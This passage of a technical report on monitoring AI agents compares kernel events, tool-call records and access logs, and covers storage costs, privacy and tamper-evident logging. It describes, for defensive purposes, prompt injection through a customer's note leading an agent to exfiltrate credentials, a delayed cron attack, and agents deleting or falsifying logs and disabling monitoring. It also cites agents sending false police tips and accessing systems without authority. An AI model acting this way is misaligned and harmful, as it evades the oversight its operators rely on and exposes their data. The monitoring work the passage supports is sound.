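For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions and got about 3,500 kernel events from each. They collected 15 types of event involving processes, files, the network and the sensor itself.

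Those sessions each had only one prompt. An average Copilot session has 52 prompts. If each of them also produced 3,500 events, the session would produce about 182,000 events, or 80 times the number of harness records. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different agents and tasks.

Some commands produce far more records. When Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, eAudit recorded 27 million system calls. An agent could start the same compilation with one tool call, and it would produce more than 250 times as many kernel records as all the harness records from the engineer's five months of work.

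Storage depends as much on the size of each record as on the number of records. The 27 million calls took up 605 MB in eAudit's compact binary format and 5.03 GB in Sysdig's, or about 22 and 186 bytes per call. Tetragon's records are much larger because they repeat details such as the command line and the parent process, which makes each one easier to understand on its own.

### What filtering saves and loses

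A company can reduce the volume by filtering events, but each kind of filter creates a gap.

Filtering by process lineage removes the activity of every other program on a shared machine, but it also misses work that the agent hands to an unrelated process, such as the delayed cron job in Bao and colleagues' test.

Filtering by path keeps only events that involve chosen files. According to the design notes in Telegen's *Security Observability*, watching individual files such as `/etc/passwd` takes few resources, while watching large folders such as `/home` takes many and is noisy. The notes contain no measurements, and Telegen's users can't yet turn this feature on. In run B, a filter that covered only standard system files would miss the theft.

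A log filtered by event type to keep only process starts would show the archive program in run B but not the file it opened or where the archive went.

Where the filtering happens also matters. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers and recorded only one. They used security-module hooks to compare three methods.

| Where the filter works | Added processor time, process test | Added processor time, file test |
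|---|---|---|
| Before the eBPF program runs | 0.45% | 7.89% |
| Inside the eBPF program | 0.85% | 8.55% |
| After collection | 1.66% | 9.55% |

Filtering after collection also produced twice as many records for the collector to write as attaching the eBPF program to one container, which keeps the program from running for the other. On a standard kernel, attaching it this way requires Linux 6.0 or later and works only with security-module hooks.

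### File reads and process starts

File activity is usually the first candidate for filtering because there is so much of it. In Houssel and colleagues' tests with tracepoints, recording file creation added 8.6% to processor time, while recording process creation added 1.2%. Starting a process is a lot of work in itself, so recording it adds a smaller percentage. The program that recorded file creation also had to examine every file that was opened to find the new ones. The difference therefore doesn't mean that each file record takes seven times as much processor time.

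A reviewer usually learns more from a program start than from a read. eAudit divides system calls into eight levels of importance, with program starts in the first, file opens and network connections in the fourth, and reads and writes in the seventh. It records all of them but sends the most important to storage first.

A company can often drop individual reads and still record which files a program opened. A program that reads a 1 GB file in 64 kB pieces makes about 16,000 `read` calls but may open the file only once. The `openat` record contains the path, which would identify the credential file in run B. Without the reads, a reviewer would not know how much data the program took, and Agent-Warden could not pass a mark from the file to the process.

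A collector can also merge events that add nothing new. If a process reads the same unchanged file 50 times, the first read already shows that the file could have influenced the process. Sekar and colleagues cite one such method that roughly halved the data, and their own improved version, which reduced the result by a further factor of four. Both preserve the links an investigator needs to trace an attack.

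### The price of a month's storage

Prices vary between providers, so this example assumes that plain cloud storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month. The table shows the cost of holding 30 days of records for the company with 10,000 sessions a day, assuming 182,000 kernel events per session.

| Records | Size of each record | Volume per day | Cost of holding 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness records | 1 kB | 23 GB | $14 a month |
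| Kernel events, eAudit's format | 22 bytes | About 41 GB | $25 a month |
| Kernel events, Sysdig's format | 186 bytes | About 340 GB | $204 a month |
| Kernel events, large text records | 1 kB | About 1,800 GB | $1,080 a month |

Plain storage is cheap partly because it doesn't index the records for searching. If a log service charged $0.50 per gigabyte received and indexed, the harness records would cost $345 a month and the largest kernel records $27,000. To spend less, the company could, for example, index process starts and connections and keep file events in compressed files until investigators needed them. Compression reduced eAudit's records of the kernel build from 605 MB to 178 MB.

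Producing this many sessions would take 37,000 engineers, so even $27,000 a month is less than a dollar per engineer. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company of this size.

### The time needed to read the records

Analysts' time can cost much more. If a detector raises 100 false alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them takes nearly 17 hours a day, or full-time work for at least two people. Most companies would also need cover at night and at weekends.

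A language model can do some of the reading, but Zheng and colleagues identify cost and delay as problems. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. The 23 GB of daily harness records would amount to almost 6 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, having a model read everything once would cost almost $6,000 a day. Using simple rules first and sending only the unusual runs to a model would be much cheaper.

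### Prompts and secrets in the telemetry

Telemetry can contain the same secrets it is meant to protect. Khan and K S searched the 102,233 Copilot records for text that looked like passwords, keys or other credentials, and found it in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Some matches may have been harmless, but 208 closely fitted the format of real access tokens. These were repeats of five different tokens across 11 sessions.

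| Where the credential-like text appeared | Records |
|---|---|
| The person's prompts | 44 |
| The agent's messages | 654 |
| Tool arguments | 628 |

Removing only the person's prompts would have left 97% of these records in place, because the agent repeated credentials in its own messages and put them into commands. Kernel telemetry can also capture credentials, because a process-start record includes the program's arguments.

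Anyone who can read the telemetry may be able to use any credentials it contains. A central store is especially attractive to an attacker because it combines records from many machines. If a company finds a working credential there, it should delete the record and also replace the credential, since someone may already have copied it.

Khan and K S's prototype, Soei, filters records before storing them, keeping only approved fields and leaving out messages, commands and tool output. This reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB, and the same search found no credentials in the result.

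A store like this omits evidence. In run B, it would contain neither the customer's note nor the line that the model copied from it. A company could instead use a pattern search to replace recognisable credentials and keep the surrounding text, but the search will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word.

### The privacy of employees

When an agent runs on an employee's computer, its telemetry also records the employee's activity. Khan and K S counted 195 times that a person returned to a session after more than 30 minutes of inactivity, with a median gap of 150 minutes. They want to help people catch up on what an agent did in their absence, but a manager could use the same timestamps to estimate when someone took a break or worked late.

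Prompts can be more revealing, because people may ask an agent about a health problem or a dispute with a colleague. Kernel records can also show which personal files and programs an employee used, unless the collector records only the agent's processes. Even with a lineage filter, some recorded actions may be the employee's own, for example if they type commands in a terminal that the agent opened.

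These risks are much smaller for the invoice agent, which runs on its own virtual machine, although its records still contain customers' details. For employees' computers, the precautions Elastic took with its Cursor records are a reasonable starting point. In some countries, an employer may also have to consult employees' representatives before collecting such records.

### Securing the sensors

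A kernel sensor needs powerful privileges, so it is another program the company has to protect. An attacker who takes over the system that manages the sensors may be able to turn them off or use them to collect passwords from every machine. In the Hugging Face incident, the secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for its monitoring sensors.

King and colleagues ran their sensor inside the agent's container, which meant giving the container permission to trace processes. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could use that permission to interfere with the sensor. A sensor outside the container can observe the same processes without giving the agent that permission.

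An attacker who gains root access can also stop the collector and destroy any records still in memory before they leave the machine. In Sekar and colleagues' single-core tests, Sysdig's tool had an average of about 35,000 records waiting in memory, while eAudit had 426. Because eAudit sends the most important calls first, on average fewer than four of its waiting records were from the most critical group.

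Sysdig says its newer product for agents keeps a kernel record that a compromised agent "cannot tamper with", but that would be hard to guarantee if the agent had root access.

Soei makes later changes to its records detectable. Each record includes a hash, a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's hash, so changing one record breaks the chain from that point on. Checking all 42,398 records took about a third of a second. But an attacker who controls the machine could change a record and recalculate its hash and every later one, so the company also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach.

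## What should a platform team record?

A platform team runs the shared systems that a company's programs and agents depend on. It has to decide separately for each deployment what to record, because an agent on a programmer's laptop and a vendor-hosted agent leave their records in different places.

### What each source covers

The table below adds a fourth source, network records, which are the logs a firewall, proxy or cloud network keeps of connections passing through it. Kernel records cover some of the same connections, but network records come from equipment outside the agent's machine.

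| Setting | Access logs | Tool-call records | Kernel events | Network records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Requests to company services, usually under the developer's name | Most actions, through the harness's export or hooks | Programs, files and connections, with a different collector for each operating system | Destinations, while the laptop uses the company's network or proxy |
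| Build pipeline | Requests to code repositories, package stores and cloud services, under the pipeline's identity | The agent's calls, if the harness sends them before the job ends | Everything on the company's own machines; on a vendor's, only if the job can load a sensor | Destinations, if jobs have to use a proxy |
| Kubernetes service | Requests to cloud services and to Kubernetes itself | Calls through the harness or an MCP gateway | All ordinary containers on a machine, from one collector | Connections between pods and to outside addresses |
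| Serverless or vendor-hosted agent | Requests to the company's own services | Whatever the company's code or the vendor exports | Usually nothing | Connections that pass through the company's network |
| Agent that acts only through remote business applications | Most actions, in as much detail as each application logs | Tool names and arguments | Connections to the applications, but not what the agent did there | The same connections |

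A build pipeline automatically tests and packages code when someone changes it. The machine that runs a job often exists only for that job, so records left on its disk disappear with it. On a serverless platform, a cloud provider runs the customer's code without giving the customer a machine to manage.

Kernel collection covers less as vendors run more of the system. *Runtime Observability for AI Agents* (Hirschberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a company's documents. If the company runs both the agent and the document database, a kernel sensor can cover both. If a vendor hosts everything, the sensor can record little more than network calls and the identity used to make them, and the company needs the vendor's audit logs for the rest.

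Before buying a hosted agent, a company should therefore ask the vendor which records it can export and how long the vendor keeps them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on when they must notify customers of an incident.

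### An order of collection

A team that can't collect everything at once could work in this order:

1. Give each agent its own identity and turn on the access logs of the services it uses.
2. Record tool calls, with identifiers for the session and for each call.
3. Record process starts and network destinations.
4. Record file writes, and reads of a short list of sensitive files.
5. Record full content, meaning prompts, model replies and tool output, but only for high-risk agents.

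Identities come first because a company can't add them to old records. If Example Co gave the invoice agent its own account today, last month's entries for `billing-jobs` would still mix the activity of three programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, also recommends that each agent have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. Access logs are useful in all five settings, and a team can usually turn them on without installing anything.

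Tool-call records connect those requests to a task. At this stage, the team needs the tool's name, the time, the outcome and a few chosen arguments, such as a command, a file path or an email recipient. It should remove recognisable credentials before storing the records. The harness should also start passing each call's identifier to the programs it starts now, so that when the company adds a kernel collector, it can link most kernel events to a tool call without relying on timing.

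Process starts and network destinations show what happens inside a tool call. File events take more resources to collect, and someone has to maintain the list of sensitive paths. File events are most useful when an agent could leave something for another program to run, as in Bao and colleagues' cron attack.

Full content is the most sensitive material, so a company needs a specific reason to keep it. For this purpose, an agent is high-risk if it reads text that outsiders can write and has access that they could misuse.

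In run B, `make-pdf` sent a credential file to an outside address. The next table shows what Example Co would learn about that run as it completed each step.

| Steps completed | What the company would know |
|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice agent read the usual table and sent the usual email |
| 1 and 2 | It made three successful tool calls, with the usual file name and recipient |
| 1 to 3 | `make-pdf` started an archive program and contacted 203.0.113.50 |
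| 1 to 4 | The archive program opened the credential file |
| 1 to 5 | The instruction came from a customer's note |

The main weakness of this order is that the company would miss the theft until it completed step 3. Before then, it would depend on narrower permissions and a network rule that blocked unfamiliar addresses.

### The case for starting with the kernel

Hirschberg recommends a kernel sensor first, tool-call records second and cloud providers' audit logs third. He argues that a company investigating a breach needs evidence the agent could not have altered. A hijacked agent may be able to turn off or falsify the records its own software produces.

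He ranks sources by how hard it is for the monitored program to interfere with them. Kernel events and cloud audit logs rank highest, followed by proxies and gateways, then records that the agent's software emits, including those in OpenTelemetry's format. Application logs and the agent's own reports rank lowest. He suggests asking whether the agent could disable each source without the operators noticing.

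This is a useful test, but it doesn't settle the order. Hirschberg gives cloud audit logs the same level of trust as kernel events, so a company that starts with access logs also starts with records the agent doesn't write. His stronger argument is that on Kubernetes, a company can install a sensor on every machine in one operation, and that sensor can find agents that nobody registered. His company, ARMO, sells such a sensor, and he doesn't compare the two orders on real incidents.

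Kernel records also contain little information about an agent's task. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop found that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. This gives a platform team a reason to add tool-call records soon after either starting point.

A company should start with kernel telemetry if it controls the Linux machines, the agent can run code it writes, and outsiders can influence what the agent reads. It should also start there if it already has kernel sensors for its other software, because including the agents takes little extra work. It should start with identities and access logs if a vendor hosts the agent or the agent acts only through remote applications, because a kernel sensor would record very little in either case. Access logs are also the better start for a small team whose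 agents run on both laptops and cloud services.

Example Co could probably set up both within days for the invoice agent, which runs on one virtual machine. The order matters more to a company with hundreds of agents.

### Recording the invoice agent

The invoice agent is a good candidate for full recording because it reads notes written by customers, can send email, and runs only once a day.

Example Co should first move the agent from `billing-jobs` to its own account. It should then keep BigQuery's access log, the mail server's log and all three tool calls with their arguments and results. It should also collect kernel records of every process start, connection and file write by the harness and its descendants. It can skip reads of ordinary system files but should record any read of a credential file.

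How long to keep these records depends on how late an incident might come to light. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, argues for long retention and gives three examples from 2026:

- A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days.
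- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent accessed the Medicare portal.
- Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

Example Co could keep access logs for a year, and tool-call and kernel records for six months. Both periods are longer than any of these delays. The customers' notes and the invoice text are more sensitive, so it could keep them for only 90 days, which would cover the first two delays but not the third. These periods are a judgement, and a company with stricter privacy duties might choose shorter ones.

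Because the agent's work is so regular, fixed rules can cover most of the alerts.

| Alert | Who answers | What they do first |
|---|---|---|
| `make-pdf` starts another program, or any program opens a credential file | On-call platform engineer | Pause the agent |
| The agent contacts an address outside its three usual services | On-call platform engineer | Pause the agent |
| The invoice has an unfamiliar bank account number or recipient | Finance team | Check the invoice before it goes out |
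| A service refuses a request, or the agent reads more than 200 rows | Platform team, the same day | Compare the request with the day's task |
| No records arrive by 6:30 | Platform team | Check the collector, then the agent |

The harness would have to check the bank account number and recipient before running `send_email`, because an alert afterwards would come too late to stop the invoice. The last rule works because the agent runs at six every morning. A lack of activity would be much weaker evidence of a problem if the agent ran only when someone needed it.

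The engineer should have authority in writing to pause the agent without asking the finance team. In June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to its source and still let the evaluation continue. Pausing the invoice agent by mistake would only delay one invoice, so the engineer can pause it first and investigate afterwards.

### Recording a coding agent

Now suppose Example Co's programmers use a coding agent on their laptops, and the same agent repairs failing tests in the build pipeline. Nobody can list in advance all the programs it will need. Its records on the laptops also reveal what employees do.

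| Record | On laptops | In the pipeline | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Code repositories, package stores and cloud services, with separate credentials for the agent where possible | The same services, with separate credentials for each job | One year |
| Tool calls | Commands, file paths, MCP servers and the source of each approval | The same | Six months |
| Process starts and destinations | The agent and its descendants | The whole job | Six months |
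| File writes | Places from which code or instructions could run later | Those places and the finished packages | Six months |
| Sensitive reads | Private keys and saved browser passwords | Keys used to sign software | Six months |
| Full content | Off by default | On for jobs that can publish software | 30 days |

The places from which code or instructions could run later include the crontab, the shell's start-up files and `AGENTS.md`. An agent writes to them much less often than to a project's source code, so the company can keep records of these writes long enough to investigate a delayed attack.

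Example Co has more reason to record activity in the pipeline than on the laptops, because the pipeline can send software to customers and its jobs contain less of any employee's private activity. Pipeline work is also more regular, so Example Co could allow a test-repair job to connect only to the code repository, the model provider and an approved package store, and raise an alert if it tries to connect anywhere else.

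On the laptops, the team should set alerts only for actions that rarely have a harmless explanation, because even Zavrak's best detector would raise about 70 false alerts in 1,000 harmless sessions. Suitable rules would flag an agent that:

- reads saved browser passwords;
- adds a job to the crontab;
- changes its own telemetry settings;
- contacts an unfamiliar address soon after reading a private key.

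Reading a `.env` file should not raise an alert by itself, since Elastic found that coding agents open these files constantly. The team could save rare programs and destinations for a weekly review.

The security team should answer the laptop alerts and ask the developer what they told the agent to do. The developer may recognise a harmless task immediately, but might not know about an instruction hidden in a file the agent read. For pipeline alerts, the on-call platform engineer should stop the job and revoke its credentials, then check whether it published anything.

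### Protecting the records

Someone may get an agent to delete or change records by asking it to, without taking over the machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write across the file system. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.

The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. A harness that exports tool calls has to send records somewhere, so in practice this means letting it add records through a collector but not read, change or delete them. The collector should send records to another machine as they arrive. Different people should administer the agent and the log store, so that one stolen account can't control both.

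Access logs need similar protection. On Google Cloud, an agent whose account could change the logging settings might turn off data access logs. A record of that change would remain, but the company would lose the entries for whatever data the agent accessed next.

Append-only storage lets a company add new records but not change old ones. Some cloud storage services can also prevent anyone, even an administrator, from deleting a file before a set date. This protects evidence, but if a password or a customer's medical details enter the store by mistake, the company may be unable to remove them until that date. It should therefore filter such data out of records before storing them.

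A hash chain like Soei's can reveal changes that the storage didn't prevent. But to check a record against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate the chain from that record onwards, which is slow for an old record in a long log.

A Merkle tree makes this check faster. The logging program hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one root hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the program supplies one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, uses this method in PunkGo, a system for recording agents' actions on personal computers. With 10,000 records, the proof needs up to 14 hashes of 32 bytes each:

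14 × 32 = 448 bytes

This matches the size that Zhang reports. An auditor could check one record this way without seeing the contents of the other 9,999.

Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo doesn't defend against someone with root access, and many developers have administrator rights on their laptops. As with Soei's chain, the company therefore needs to keep a copy of the root hash elsewhere. For the invoice agent, Example Co could store a new copy every few minutes. An attacker could then make undetected changes only to records added since the last copy.

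Hashes also can't show whether a record was true or complete when the program wrote it. A hijacked harness could add a false tool call without breaking the chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. If the mail server logged two messages from the invoice agent and the harness recorded only one call to `send_email`, Example Co would know something was missing. This comparison requires accurate clocks on both machines, or an identifier that appears in both records.

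### What law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act and the recent government guidance on agents call for logs, but they don't require companies to record process starts or system calls. In some cases, a company might still decide that it needs process records to meet a broader duty.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by biometric features such as their faces. Logs for those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

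"High-risk" has a legal meaning here that differs from its use in step 5. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment and decisions about people's credit. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that prepares routine invoices or repairs software tests normally would not.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which summarizes the amendments that took effect in July 2026, says the start date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices, Article 12 applies from 2 August 2028.

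Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. The new dates apply to both articles. However, EU data protection law requires a company to justify how long it keeps personal data.

If an agent in a high-risk system can run its own code, the system's provider might need process records to identify the risks that Article 12 describes. This is an interpretation of a general duty, and under the Act the events to record depend on the system's intended purpose.

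US guidance on agents is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but can also apply to companies that deploy them. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a September 2026 executive order requires.

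According to TechRadar, the practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host and the network. Host monitoring could include process starts, which is the closest the recent guidance comes to recommending that teams record them. The article criticises the list for omitting identity, because the logs of systems that receive agents' requests provide evidence that the agents don't write themselves. Mitiga's chief operating officer has an interest in this argument because the company sells security monitoring for cloud accounts, but OpenAI's alert of 19 July supports it.

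The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend that operators have shutdown policies for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them, and check that logging works before restarting an agent. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys like OpenAI's tripwires.

On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle.

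The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend logging tool use and results in human-readable form and comparing agents' behaviour with baselines. They also advise monitoring "internal processes", but their examples are prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions, and they don't mention operating-system processes.

International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 reached a similar view. One of their ten principles for managing agents is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. They ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and ask the organisations that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. Their list doesn't include process starts.

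More specific US guidance may follow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for detailed security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, its only draft was an annotated outline for predictive AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also update its general log management guidance to cover telemetry and forensic evidence from AI systems.
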